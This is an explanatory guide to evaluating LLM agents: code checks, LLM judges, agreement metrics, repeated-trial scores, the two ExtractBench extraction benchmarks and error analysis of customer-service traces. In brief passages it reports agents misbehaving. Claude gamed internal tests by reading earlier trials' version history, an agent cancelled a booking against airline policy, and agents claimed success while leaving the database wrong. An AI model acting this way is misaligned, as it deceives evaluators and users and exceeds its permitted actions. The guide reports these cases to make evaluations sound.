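# Designing evaluations for LLM agents with large output spaces: failure taxonomies, code checks and LLM judges

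## How an agent evaluation works and why large output spaces are hard to grade

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over several steps, using tools such as a database or a web browser and acting on what they return. In an agent evaluation, someone gives the agent a task, lets it run and scores the result. Scoring is easy when the result is one letter on a multiple-choice exam. It is harder when the agent reads a stack of invoices, changes a customer's booking or writes a market report, because the result has many more parts and nobody can list every right version in advance, let alone every wrong one. Evaluators grade this work with programs, other language models and people, and each kind of grader makes different errors.

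### The parts of an evaluation

Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, explains the basic terms using an agent that books flights. A *task* is a single test with fixed inputs and success criteria, such as a request for a seat to Oslo on Tuesday. Each attempt at the task is a *trial*, and evaluators usually run several because models behave differently from run to run. The *trace* is the full record of a trial, including messages, tool calls and results (Anthropic calls it a transcript, and others call it a trajectory). The *outcome* is the state of files, databases or other systems when the trial ends. A *grader* is anything that scores an output, an outcome or a trace, and one task can have several.

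An agent may end a trial by writing "Your flight has been booked", which is part of the trace. The outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation, so the evaluation checks the database. A trace can look successful even when the outcome is wrong. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that call the right tool on the wrong record, or that send an acceptable reply but leave the database unchanged. Its benchmark of 507 business tasks, Thinkingbox-Bench, therefore checks the final state of the database and fails a trial for extra changes as well as missing ones.

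An agent can also reach the correct outcome through a faulty process. If it skips the identity check before booking, it leaves the same row in the database as an agent that performs the check. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) argues for testing the trace because many failures are visible only there. Anthropic warns against requiring a particular sequence of tool calls, since agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not think of. An evaluation can follow both recommendations if its trace checks cover only what the task requires, which includes the identity check but probably not the order in which the agent looked at flights.

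### Too many wrong answers to list

The *output space* of a task is the set of all results an agent could produce for it, right or wrong. Suppose an agent reads a form and fills in 40 fields. Each field can be right, missing, wrong or invented (the agent supplied a value where the form has none), so there are 4^40 possible patterns, or about 10^24. A program going through a billion patterns per second would need about 38 million years to cover them all.

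The number is smaller for any one form, because an agent cannot invent a value that the form contains. If all 40 values are present, each field has three possibilities, which still gives 3^40, or about 10^19, combinations. Both figures undercount the possible outputs, because "wrong" covers every incorrect date or amount that the agent might have written.

Evaluators therefore list kinds of failure instead of possible outputs. In field-by-field scoring, for example, a grader gives each field one of four labels, so a form with 40 fields requires 40 verdicts. A *failure mode* is a recurring, named way in which an agent goes wrong, and a *failure taxonomy* is an organised list of failure modes with definitions. A useful failure mode often covers several fields. If the agent reads the wrong row of a table, ten fields may be wrong at once, and a developer learns more from "read the wrong row"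 than from ten separate errors.

### More than one right answer

If the customer asks for any morning flight under $300, several reservations would satisfy the request. A market report has no single correct text. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "open-ended" for evaluations with many possible correct responses. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government-backed institutes.

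Software testers met this difficulty long before language models. A *test oracle* is a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. The term goes back to William Howden's work in 1978. The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of making that distinction for a given input. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, illustrates its formal notation with a program that squares its input. The single equation output = input² separates correct from incorrect results for infinitely many pairs of input and output.

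A task with a large output space can still be graded if someone can state the property that separates good results from bad ones. For example, a program can check any database the agent might leave behind against the rule "exactly one new reservation for this customer, departing before noon, under $300, and no other record changed." A criterion such as "the report is well argued" is harder to turn into a rule.

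Even a grading rule that someone can state may be wrong. It may accept a wrong output, which is a *false pass*, or reject a correct one, which is a *false fail*. Barr and colleagues call a grader, or test oracle, sound if it accepts only correct behaviour (no false passes) and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour (no false fails). They note that test oracles cannot in general be both. Huo and colleagues add that whether an agent's output is acceptable can depend on who is asking, so an answer that suits a product manager may not suit a technical lead. A check has to allow for this variation and still detect real failures, but loosening it to remove false fails tends to let in false passes.

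### Programs, models and people as graders

A *code check* is a program that applies a fixed rule without calling a model. It may compare strings, run tests on code that the agent wrote, or query a database. Anthropic describes code checks as fast, cheap, objective, reproducible and easy to debug. Their main weakness is that they are brittle. For example, a check that searches the agent's reply for the word "booked" rejects "You're all set for Tuesday". Code checks also lack nuance, which limits them on more subjective tasks.

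A code check can be reproducible and still wrong, because it is software and can contain bugs. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) audited the scoring function of *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The function resets the database and replays a reference solution to work out the correct final state, but it never restores the agent's changes. The benchmark's own runner takes its score before this can cause errors. Chen's separate scoring program read the database afterwards and found the reference solution's changes there, so it passed agents for work they had not done. When Chen replayed the recorded tool calls on a clean database, the success rate over 4,320 trials fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and a different agent ranked first. Chen points out that scoring functions are rarely tested, even though every benchmark run uses them.

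An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to grade an agent's work, often against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that a good output should meet. Anthropic says judges are flexible, scale well and can handle nuance and free-form text. But they cost more than code, their verdicts can vary between runs, and they need calibration against human graders. Even a judge with stable verdicts needs calibration. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found that a judge repeated its own verdict on 98.2% of 2,160 customer-service trials but agreed with a comparison of database states on only 56.2%. In one of those trials, an agent cancelled a reservation against airline policy. The judge read the conversation, which ended politely, and passed the agent.

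When no automatic method can determine whether an output is correct, people have to grade it as a last resort. In its guide, Anthropic describes human grading as the gold standard for quality and the way to calibrate LLM judges, but also as slow, expensive and often reliant on experts who are hard to find in large numbers. Experts also disagree, so Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

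Anthropic generally advises using deterministic graders (code checks) where possible, LLM judges where necessary or where the task needs flexibility, and people sparingly, for validation. It suggests using a separate judge for each dimension of quality and letting judges answer "Unknown" when the evidence is insufficient. It also tells evaluators to read traces alongside the grades, since the grader may have rejected a valid solution. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a practitioners' guide that grew out of a course for engineers, recommends the same order of preference based on the work each grader requires. A judge needs upwards of 100 hand-labelled examples and weekly upkeep, while a simple assertion takes almost no work.

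The preference for code also has a drawback. The International Network's guidance warns that automating an evaluation pushes evaluators towards what a machine can score easily and away from what they set out to measure. A database query can show whether the reservation exists, but not whether the agent misled the customer about the refund terms. An evaluation made only of such queries would give full marks to an agent that made the reservation but misled the customer.

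### Measuring a grader's mistakes

Evaluators find out how far to trust an LLM judge by having people grade a sample of the same outputs and comparing their verdicts with the judge's. Suppose people fail 20 of 100 outputs, and the judge flags 12 of those 20 along with 4 of the other 80.

| | Judge flags a failure | Judge passes the output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People fail the output | 12 | 8 (false passes) | 20 |
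| People pass the output | 4 (false fails) | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The judge and people agree on 12 + 76 = 88 of the 100 outputs, so agreement is 88%. The *catch rate*, the share of real failures that the judge flags, is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The *false-alarm rate*, the share of correct outputs that it flags, is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Agreement is high even though the judge misses 40% of failures, because most outputs are correct. A judge that passed every output would still reach 80% agreement while catching no failures. The judge flags 16% of outputs, while people found failures in 20%, but an evaluator who knows the catch rate and false-alarm rate can correct for this difference.

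*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement after subtracting what chance would produce. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the general formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Cohen's version bases chance agreement on how often each grader fails an output. Here, people fail 20% of outputs and the judge fails 16%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would fail the same output in 0.20 × 0.16 = 3.2% of cases and both would pass it in 0.80 × 0.84 = 67.2%, so chance agreement is 70.4%. The observed agreement is 88%, which makes kappa (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704), or about 0.59. This result depends heavily on how chance is defined. If each grader is instead assumed to toss a fair coin, chance agreement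 is 50% and the same table gives a kappa of 0.76.

Agreement and kappa both depend on how common failures are. Suppose the same judge, with its 60% catch rate and 5% false-alarm rate, grades 1,000 outputs of which only 20 are failures. It flags 12 of the 20 failures and 49 of the 980 correct outputs. Agreement rises to 94.3%, while kappa drops to about 0.27. About four in five of the judge's flags are now false alarms, and someone has to review them.

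*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) raises both objections and adds that kappa measures consistency between two graders, not how well a judge matches the truth. This argument is strongest where the truth is known independently. In most agent evaluations, the "truth" is another set of human labels with its own errors, so kappa still has some use, particularly for checking whether two people apply a rubric the same way. hamel.dev recommends it for that purpose. For judges, it recommends tracking both the catch rate and the share of good outputs that the judge correctly passes (100% minus the false-alarm rate), and setting targets based on the consequences of a missed failure or a wasted review.

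### Success over repeated trials

Because agents vary between runs, a single success rate doesn't measure how dependable they are. Two measures address this. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. *pass^k*, which *τ-bench* introduced for work such as customer service, is the chance that all k succeed. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has a pass@3 of 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, and a pass^3 of 0.75³, about 42%. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one good result is enough and pass^k where users expect the agent to work every time.

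Both measures average over tasks, and the 42% assumes the agent has the same 75% chance on every task. An agent that always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest also averages 75%, but its pass^3 is 75% instead of 42%. Li and colleagues ran 18 models twenty times on each of their 507 tasks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of trials and had a pass^20 of 47.53%, so most of its successes came from tasks it solved every time. With an equal chance on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once but only 10.93% all twenty times.

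These calculations also assume that trials do not influence one another. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history from earlier trials, and advises starting each trial from a clean environment.

Grader errors also compound over repeated trials. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of correct outputs, independently on each trial, a perfect agent would have a measured pass^20 of 0.95^20, or about 36%.

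## Scoring data extracted from documents in the two ExtractBench benchmarks

Companies that handle documents in bulk often need to extract data that a program can read, such as the borrower, principal and maturity date of a loan agreement. They list the fields they want in a *schema*, which gives each field a name, a type and usually a short description. The extraction system receives the document and the schema and returns JSON, a text format that pairs each field name (a *key*) with its value. Most fields have one correct value that a person can look up, so a grader can compare the output with a reference answer, even though there are an enormous number of possible wrong outputs.

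Two unrelated benchmarks for extracting data from documents appeared in 2026, both named *ExtractBench*. In February, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) at Contextual AI released 35 PDF documents with 12,867 values to extract. In July, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) at LlamaIndex, which sells extraction software, released 370 documents with 4,869 pages. Contextual AI tested models that answer in a single call. LlamaIndex also tested commercial extraction services and coding agents, which can write and run programs to work through a file. The two teams made opposite choices about missing keys, near matches and LLM judges, and each choice brings its own grading errors.

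### Listing failures from the schema

An evaluator can draw up a first list of failures from the schema alone, before running any system. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish four kinds of error:

- *structural error*: the output is not valid JSON, or it nests fields wrongly
- *omission*: the output lacks a value that the document contains
- *hallucination*: the output has a value that the document does not contain
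- *accuracy error*: the system extracted the value incorrectly

A structural error can spoil the entire output, while the other three error types can occur in any field. A simple schema with 13 fields therefore has 39 possible field-level failures.

Many schemas also ask for lists of records. A fund's report, for example, may list hundreds of holdings, each with a name, a number of shares and a value. Zhang and colleagues say that typical failures on long lists include dropping, duplicating or inventing records, merging two into one, and attaching a value to the wrong record.

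Dividing wrong values further can help. In *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) tested extraction from 995 synthetic e-mails. They separated values with the wrong content from values with the right content but the wrong type, such as the text "42" where the schema requires a number. A developer can fix the wrong type with one line of conversion code, but that code can't correct wrong content.

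Finding the likely causes of these failures requires looking at the documents, because the schema does not show them. Zhang and colleagues tagged their documents by extraction task, image quality, table layout, length and business domain, and linked many of the tags to a typical failure. Systems can put values in the wrong column when a heading spans several columns, invent values when a form has many blanks, and pick the wrong occurrence of a figure that recurs throughout a long report. The benchmark also includes 38 documents twice, once clean and once as a degraded scan, with the same schema and reference answers, so any difference in score within a pair comes from the scan. The tags describe documents rather than runs, so an evaluator who wants to know where a particular run went wrong usually has to read its trace.

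### Blank fields and missing keys

Some fields have no answer because they are blank in the document. JSON has a value, *null*, for this case. For each field, an output can therefore contain an answer, contain null, or omit the key.

Ferguson and colleagues treat present, null and MISSING as separate states. They record an omission when the reference answer has a value and the output lacks the key, and a hallucination when the reference is null and the output has a value. They distinguish the two errors because a hallucination may put false information into a company's records, while an omission loses true information.

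Zhang and colleagues score a missing key the same as a null. Either one is correct for a blank field and wrong for a field with a value. This avoids penalizing a system for leaving out blank fields, which makes no difference to many programs. But it also gives the same credit to a system that read a blank field and one that never read it. On a form with 100 fields, 60 of them blank, a system that returned one correct value and nothing else would get 61 fields right. An evaluator with sparse forms should therefore also report accuracy on the filled fields alone.

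In the scoring used by Tenckhoff and colleagues, a missing key counted twice, once as a missing key and once as a missing value. Partly for this reason, they gave keys only a quarter of the weight in their field score and values three quarters.

### Contextual AI's separate rule for each field

A grader must also decide when two values count as the same. Ferguson and colleagues argue that no single rule works for a whole schema. An agreement's ID must match exactly, a principal amount may differ by rounding, and "ABC Corp" and "ABC Corporation" are the same borrower. In their benchmark, the schema's author writes a comparison rule next to each field, and the grading program applies it. The table lists the main rules, each with a constructed example of an error it could cause.

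| Comparison rule | Intended use | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | IDs and codes | Rejects "AB 102" for "AB-102" |
| Text, ignoring capitals | Units and statuses | Accepts "mW" (milliwatts) for "MW" (megawatts) |
| Edit distance | Text that may contain typos | Accepts "10 July 2025" for "10 June 2025" |
| Exact number | Counts | Rejects a rounded figure |
| Number within 0.1% | Amounts | Accepts $250,100,000 for $250,000,000 |
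| Equivalence, as judged by a model | Names and free text | Accepts a subsidiary for its parent company |

*Edit distance* is the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another. Graders usually divide it by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1 to get a similarity score. Ferguson and colleagues set the passing score at 0.8. The score compares spelling, which can be a poor guide to meaning. Turning "10 June 2025" into "10 July 2025" takes two changes in 12 characters, so the wrong date passes with a score of 0.83. "ABC Corp" and "ABC Corporation" are the same company, but they differ by seven characters out of 15, and the score of 0.53 is a fail.

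For names and free text, the benchmark therefore uses an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A domain expert can add instructions for a field, such as treating "Inc" and "Incorporated" as equivalent. The judge can accept wordings that nobody listed in advance. However, Ferguson and colleagues do not compare its verdicts with human ones, so its catch rate and false-alarm rate on these fields are unknown.

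The judge also belongs to the same model family as two of the six models it graded, and those two ranked first and second overall. Favouritism probably explains little of that result, because Gemini 3 Flash led mainly by producing the most valid JSON (25 of its 35 outputs), and an ordinary program rather than the judge checks whether JSON is valid.

### LlamaIndex's strict equality

Zhang and colleagues score extracted data with a program that rewrites dates from eight common formats into a standard one, collapses extra spaces and then requires the extracted value to equal the reference value. They use no LLM judge and allow no numerical tolerance. The comparison is case-sensitive, and the text "1,000" does not equal the number 1000. The only exceptions are two free-text fields, which the program compares by edit distance to keep the results comparable with those of another benchmark. The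 same output always gets the same score, which anyone can reproduce.

On its own, such a strict rule would reject many correct answers, so the LlamaIndex team reduces the problem before scoring begins. Field descriptions in the schema specify the required format, and the reference answer can list several acceptable readings, any of which passes. The team also wrote exceptions for particular fields on scanned forms, such as accepting either "false" or null for an unticked checkbox, or comparing phone numbers by their last ten digits. People thus settle in advance many of the questions that a judge would answer during grading. If nobody thought of a correct variant, however, the program will reject it every time.

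Scoring every field by the same rule can treat harmless and harmful errors alike. In one of the benchmark's documents, a list of parties in a bankruptcy case, an extraction service from the company Extend made two one-character mistakes in the first two records. It read "ATTN" as "ATIN" in a postal address, which would not stop a letter from arriving. It also read a hyphen as a full stop in an e-mail address, which would stop an e-mail from arriving. Strict equality fails both fields, while an edit-distance rule with a threshold of 0.8 would pass both.

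With Contextual AI's approach, whoever writes the schema could distinguish these errors without a judge by requiring an exact match for e-mail addresses and allowing small differences in postal addresses. Choosing a rule for each field is a separate decision from using a model as a grader, so an evaluator can adopt per-field rules, apply nearly all of them with code, and keep a judge for the few fields whose correct wordings nobody can list. Choosing the rules well takes time, and in a schema with hundreds of fields, some of the choices will probably be wrong.

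### Matching the records in a list

Before a grader can compare the values in a list, it has to decide which output record corresponds to which reference record. The simplest method is to go by position. Suppose a fund report lists four holdings and the system drops the first:

| Position | Reference answer | Output | Result by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder, 100 shares, $2,000 | Birch, 250 shares, $5,500 | Wrong |
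| 2 | Birch, 250 shares, $5,500 | Cedar, 400 shares, $3,200 | Wrong |
| 3 | Cedar, 400 shares, $3,200 | Dogwood, 150 shares, $900 | Wrong |
| 4 | Dogwood, 150 shares, $900 | (none) | Missing |

The system extracted three of the four holdings perfectly, but comparison by position fails every record. Both benchmarks therefore align the records first. Alignment pairs Birch with Birch, Cedar with Cedar and Dogwood with Dogwood, and leaves Alder without a partner. *Precision*, the share of returned items that are correct, is 3 out of 3, or 1. *Recall*, the share of expected items that the system returned correctly, is 3 out of 4, or 0.75. The usual way to combine them is *F1*:

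F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.75 / 1.75 ≈ 0.86

LlamaIndex's program finds the pairing with the *Hungarian algorithm*, a standard method for optimal one-to-one matching. Here there are 24 ways to pair the three output records with the four reference records. The algorithm finds the pairing with the fewest mismatched values overall, without having to try them all. The program then counts individual values, here three per record. Other list failures leave different traces in the scores, as this table shows for the same four holdings:

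| Failure | Correct values | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops Alder | 9 of 9 returned, 12 expected | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Returns Birch twice | 12 of 15 returned, 12 expected | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Invents a fifth holding | 12 of 15 returned, 12 expected | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Merges Birch and Cedar into "Birch, 250 shares, $3,200" | 8 of 9 returned, 12 expected | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
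| Swaps the dollar values of Birch and Cedar | 10 of 12 returned, 12 expected | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Zhang and colleagues report precision and recall separately because low recall with high precision points to dropped records. But the scores do not distinguish duplicated records from invented ones. To count the two separately, a grader also has to check whether each surplus record copies another.

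The algorithm always picks the most favourable pairing, which can make a serious error look smaller. Suppose the system attaches every name to the next holding's figures. Pairing the records by name would make two of the three values in each wrong, for a score of 33%. The algorithm instead pairs them by their figures, so only the names count as wrong and the system scores 67%, although every extracted holding is false. *VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026), IBM's benchmark of filled-in government forms, uses the same algorithm and lists values attached to the wrong field within a row as a limitation of its matching.

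micro1's *LongExtractionBench*, a benchmark of very long documents, instead pairs records by the field or fields that its program selects as best identifying a row. This would expose the shifted names. But if a system misreads one digit of an identifier, the row counts as both missing and surplus, even when all its other values are right.

Contextual AI uses an LLM judge to match the records. The judge receives both lists and the comparison rules, and returns the matched pairs, the missed records and the surplus ones. It may recognise that two citations refer to the same work even when one abbreviates the authors' names and the other shortens the title, whereas a program that counts exact matches would find nothing in common. However, a matching mistake affects every value in the records concerned, and some of the benchmark's research papers cite more than 100 works. Code is safer for matching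 records that have reliable identifiers or several exact values.

### Checking where a value came from

A correct value is easier to trust if a reviewer can see where it came from. LlamaIndex's benchmark therefore also scores *grounding*, the location the system gives for each value. A value counts as grounded at page level if it is correct and the system names the right page. At word level, the system must also draw a box around the value, and that box must overlap enough with one the benchmark's makers verified.

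The program measures overlap by *intersection over union*, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, with a threshold of 0.5. A box of the right size can be off by a third of its width and still pass. A box around an entire table cell fails if the cell has more than twice the area of the word inside it, although a reviewer would find the word immediately. Some of the low word-level scores may therefore reflect boxes that are good enough in practice.

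LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, LlamaIndex's own product, scored highest, at 84.9% at page level and 46.4% at word level. Coding agents and models called directly scored zero because they returned no locations. The benchmark prompted them only for values, so these zeros do not show whether they could have supplied locations if asked.

### From correct fields to correct documents

A system can score high per field and still make errors in many documents. If it gets 98% of fields right and its errors are independent, a document with 50 fields has a 0.98^50, or about 36%, chance of being fully correct. In practice errors tend to cluster, as when a system reads the wrong row of a table. At the same 98%, the share of fully correct documents could be anywhere from 0%, if every document has one wrong field, to 98%, if 2% of documents are entirely wrong, so an evaluator has to measure that share directly.

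On VAREX, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.0% of fields right and 82.8% of documents fully right. The forms average about 12 fields, so if errors were independent, roughly 78% of documents would be fully right. The gap was wider on LLMStructBench, where GPT-4o had a field score of 0.96 and a document score of 0.52, although each e-mail contained only about five to nine values. One reason is that the field score gives credit for correct keys and partial credit for nearly correct text, while the document score requires everything to match.

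The more useful figure depends on how the output is used. If staff review every document, the field score indicates how much they will have to correct. If the data goes straight into a payment system, the share of fully correct documents is more informative.

The two benchmarks also weight documents differently. Contextual AI's overall pass rate counts every schema field once per document. Its seven financial filings have 369 fields each and supply 84% of all verdicts, so they dominate the result. LlamaIndex calculates an F1 score for each document and then averages the scores, so a creditor list with 86,242 values has the same weight as a one-page form.

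### What the benchmarks found

Contextual AI tested six models: GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. None produced a valid output for the 369-field schema. Across all five document types, about half of the 210 outputs were valid, and 4.6% of fields passed. Without the financial filings, the pass rate was 28.0%.

Valid JSON did not guarantee correct content. On tables of sports results, 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% of fields passed. Ferguson and colleagues attribute the low pass rate to their scoring of lists, which penalised differences in how the models structured the athletes' records even when most individual values were right. The 12.5% therefore understates how well the models read the tables. A low score like this is a reason to check the individual values before concluding that a model cannot read a document.

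The invalid outputs are just as hard to interpret. Of the 103 failures, 31 came from a stray comma before a closing bracket, which a more tolerant program would have accepted. Another 20 occurred because Claude's interface did not take PDFs of more than 100 pages. A zero in these cases is weak evidence of whether the model could find the values. A more extreme example is in VAREX, where the small model Qwen3-VL 2B scored 34.2% on images of the forms, largely because it often wrapped its answers in parts of the schema. It scored 91.5% on the documents where it followed the format. Reporting structural errors separately would show the model's developer that formatting was the main problem.

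Developers can force a model's output to follow the schema, but this does not make the content correct. Tenckhoff and colleagues compared including the schema in the prompt with also enforcing it through the model's interface. Across all the models they tested, enforcement cut complete failures from 1,597 to 18, but wrong values and surplus keys rose from 14,171 to 20,652, and fully correct outputs fell slightly, from 7,791 to 7,646. A check for valid JSON would have recorded a large improvement. When Ferguson and colleagues repeated their experiment with enforced schemas, even validity fell, from 51% to 37%, partly because the providers rejected some schemas as too complex.

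The models that scored zero on the 369-field schema were released in 2025 and had to write the whole answer in one go. In LlamaIndex's tests in June and July 2026, the coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, returned an output for all 370 documents, including tax returns with more than 1,300 fields. It scored 90.3% on documents whose schemas had more than 150 fields.

Length remained a problem for models called directly. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those of more than 50. On the long documents its precision was 83.7% and its recall 26.5%, so most of what it returned was right, but it left out most of the records. The dropped holding in the example above is the same kind of error on a much smaller scale. A person who spot-checked the returned values against the document would find few errors and could easily miss the omissions unless they also counted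 the records.

LlamaIndex's own product, LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, ranks first on LlamaIndex's benchmark with 95.6%, ahead of Codex with 93.6% and Reducto's Deep Extract with 90.4%. The company launched this version of the product together with the benchmark, according to LlamaIndex's *Introducing ExtractBench*. The code and data are public, and LlamaIndex also runs a leaderboard on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Public, deterministic scoring makes it hard to favour a product in the grading, but a vendor still chooses the documents, the schema design and the settings for its competitors' products.

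LongExtractionBench shows how much such decisions may matter. Reducto commissioned the benchmark and wrote parts of the methodology, and Reducto's product came first. On the documents that each system completed, Reducto's recall was 99.6% and LlamaExtract's was 77.5%. Different products came first in the two benchmarks, but the results do not contradict each other, because LongExtractionBench used an older and cheaper version of LlamaExtract and much longer documents, averaging 358 pages.

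In November, LlamaIndex published *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a harder successor to ExtractBench with the same scoring program and 100 synthetic documents. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 extracted 61 documents without any error, Codex with GPT-6 Astra 59, and the best version of LlamaExtract, LlamaIndex's own product, 56. The team tried each document on a group of extraction systems and aimed for documents that few or none of them could extract perfectly. The 61% therefore measures performance on deliberately difficult cases and is a poor guide to performance on ordinary paperwork, where many systems now score above 95% on older benchmarks.

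### Errors in the reference answers

All these scores assume that the reference answers are correct. Contextual AI had three people write them by hand, which took 67.9 hours, including 56.1 on seven financial filings. Reviewers checked the answers, but Ferguson and colleagues do not report how often the annotators agreed, so readers cannot estimate how many errors remain.

LlamaIndex produced reference answers in three ways. For long synthetic lists, the team generated the data first and then made a PDF from it, so the correct values were already known. For 169 scanned forms, a person checked every field. For other real documents, several extraction systems filled in the same schema, and the values on which they all agreed became reference answers. Two coding agents examined each disagreement, and a person decided the cases that the agents could not settle with confidence.

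Using the answers on which several systems agree as reference answers saves a great deal of labour, but the systems can share a mistake. If they all misread a faint 8 as a 3, the 3 becomes the reference answer. The grader then passes every system that repeats the error and fails any that reads the page correctly. LlamaIndex tries to prevent this by combining systems from different model families. micro1 drafted its reference answers with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and had people check a sample of the values on which the two models agreed. It still warns that the answers may share blind spots with the systems under test.

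Generating documents from known data does not remove every error in the reference answers either, as VAREX shows. Barzelay and colleagues put a unique marker in each box of blank government forms. A language model then read each form and named the fields, and a program replaced the markers with realistic values. The value in each box is therefore known exactly, but the model may have named a box wrongly, for instance by confusing city and state. In that case the reference answer has the right value under the wrong name.

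The IBM team checked for such errors automatically, then with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and finally by hand. They removed faulty documents and excluded 610 fields from scoring. Barzelay and colleagues estimate that about 98.5% of the remaining reference values are correct. For 91 of the 1,777 documents, none of the 18 models they tested on images got a perfect score. The team examined a sample of these documents and found that most of the best model's "errors" were faults in the reference answers.

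A 1.5% error rate in the reference answers limits what the benchmark can measure. If the errors are spread independently over forms with 12 fields, a perfect extraction system would match the reference on every field in only about 83% of documents (0.985^12). Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 82.8%, so by this rough calculation it may already be close to the highest score the reference answers allow. Barzelay and colleagues advise against reading much into differences of one percentage point or less among models above 95%.

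The easiest way to find such errors is to check the fields where many systems are marked wrong. Both LlamaIndex benchmarks used this method to correct reference answers, schemas and faulty documents. It misses cases where the systems and the reference answer share the same mistake, because those fields are scored as correct. To find them, a person has to read a random sample of documents, including ones that every system passed. When Barzelay and colleagues checked 60 documents that their earlier reviews had not flagged, they found six more errors in about 660 fields.

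## Building a failure list by reading an agent's traces

An evaluator can list an extraction system's possible failures before running it, because the schema specifies every field the system can get wrong. Customer conversations have no schema, so for agents that hold them, Hamel Husain, a machine-learning consultant, and Shreya Shankar, a computer scientist, recommend reading traces and building the list from what went wrong. They teach this method, called *error analysis*, in the course behind the hamel.dev guide. Engineers had already used it on earlier machine-learning systems, and its two central steps come from qualitative social science.

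Their main teaching example is Nurture Boss, an AI assistant for companies that manage apartment buildings. It answers residents and prospective tenants by text message, e-mail, voice and web chat, looks up vacant apartments, books tours and transfers some conversations to staff. The company let Husain use anonymised traces in public demonstrations, so outsiders can see real traces, the notes written about them and the categories those notes were sorted into.

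Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, set out the steps. They revised the page in September 2026, and a coding agent such as Claude Code now does part of the work:

1. The coding agent groups the logged traces by similarity and picks a varied pool of about 100.
2. A person who knows the business reads at least 30 of them and writes free notes on what went wrong (*open coding*).
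3. The person groups the notes into named failure modes (*axial coding*) and counts them.
4. The coding agent searches the rest of the pool for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion.
5. The work stops when new traces neither reveal a failure mode nor change an existing one, a point that social scientists call *theoretical saturation*.

In 2025 they advised reading all 100 by hand. In *Error analysis to find failure modes*, his notes from the course, Strick van Linschoten (2025) estimates that this takes about an hour and recalls Husain calling 100 a "magic number" to get people started. An hour is realistic for short chats, which Husain scans in about 30 seconds each, but the trace of a coding agent that worked all afternoon would take far longer to read.

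### Notes on the first failure

In open coding, the reader has no prepared list of categories. The table shows six of Husain's notes from two interviews with him and Shankar, *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders* (Lenny's Podcast, 2025) and *How to Master AI Evals*. It matches each note to the closest of his final categories.

| What happened | Husain's note | Category |
|---|---|---|
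| A customer wanted a one-bedroom apartment with a study. The agent had no information and let the conversation end. | "Should have handed off to a human" | Human handoff or transfer |
| The agent transferred a resident's call without a word. | "Did not confirm call transfer with user" | Human handoff or transfer |
| A customer's sentences arrived in pieces over several text messages, and the agent could not follow them. | "Conversation flow is janky because of text message" | Conversational flow |
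| The agent promised to look for a different bathroom layout and never did. | "Told user that it would check on bathrooms, but didn't do it" | Follow-up promises not kept |
| The agent used formatting codes that a phone displays as stray asterisks and brackets. | "Rendered markdown in a text message" | Formatting error |
| A customer asked to move a tour, and the agent booked a second one. | "We don't do rescheduling" | Tour scheduling and rescheduling |

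A useful note on a trace describes what happened. Shankar warns that neither a person nor a model can later sort a note that consists only of the word "janky". *Building eval systems that improve your AI product* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) recommends writing notes that a new employee could understand. The reader also marks each trace as a pass or a fail and gives a reason either way.

Readers focus on the first failure in a trace because early errors cause later ones. In one conversation, the agent offered a virtual tour of a building that has none, then booked an in-person tour and confirmed it as a virtual one. Counting the offer, the booking and the confirmation separately would make one mistake look like three. The double booking in the table came from the same conversation but had a different cause, so Husain noted it too. The current instructions let readers record every independent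 failure if they have time.

Recording only the first failure in each trace makes late failures look rarer than they are. Suppose one failure occurs early in 30% of traces and another occurs late in 20%, independently of the first. A reader who stops at the first failure will record the late one in only 14% of traces. When developers fix the early failure, the recorded rate of the late one will rise to 20%, although the agent has not got worse.

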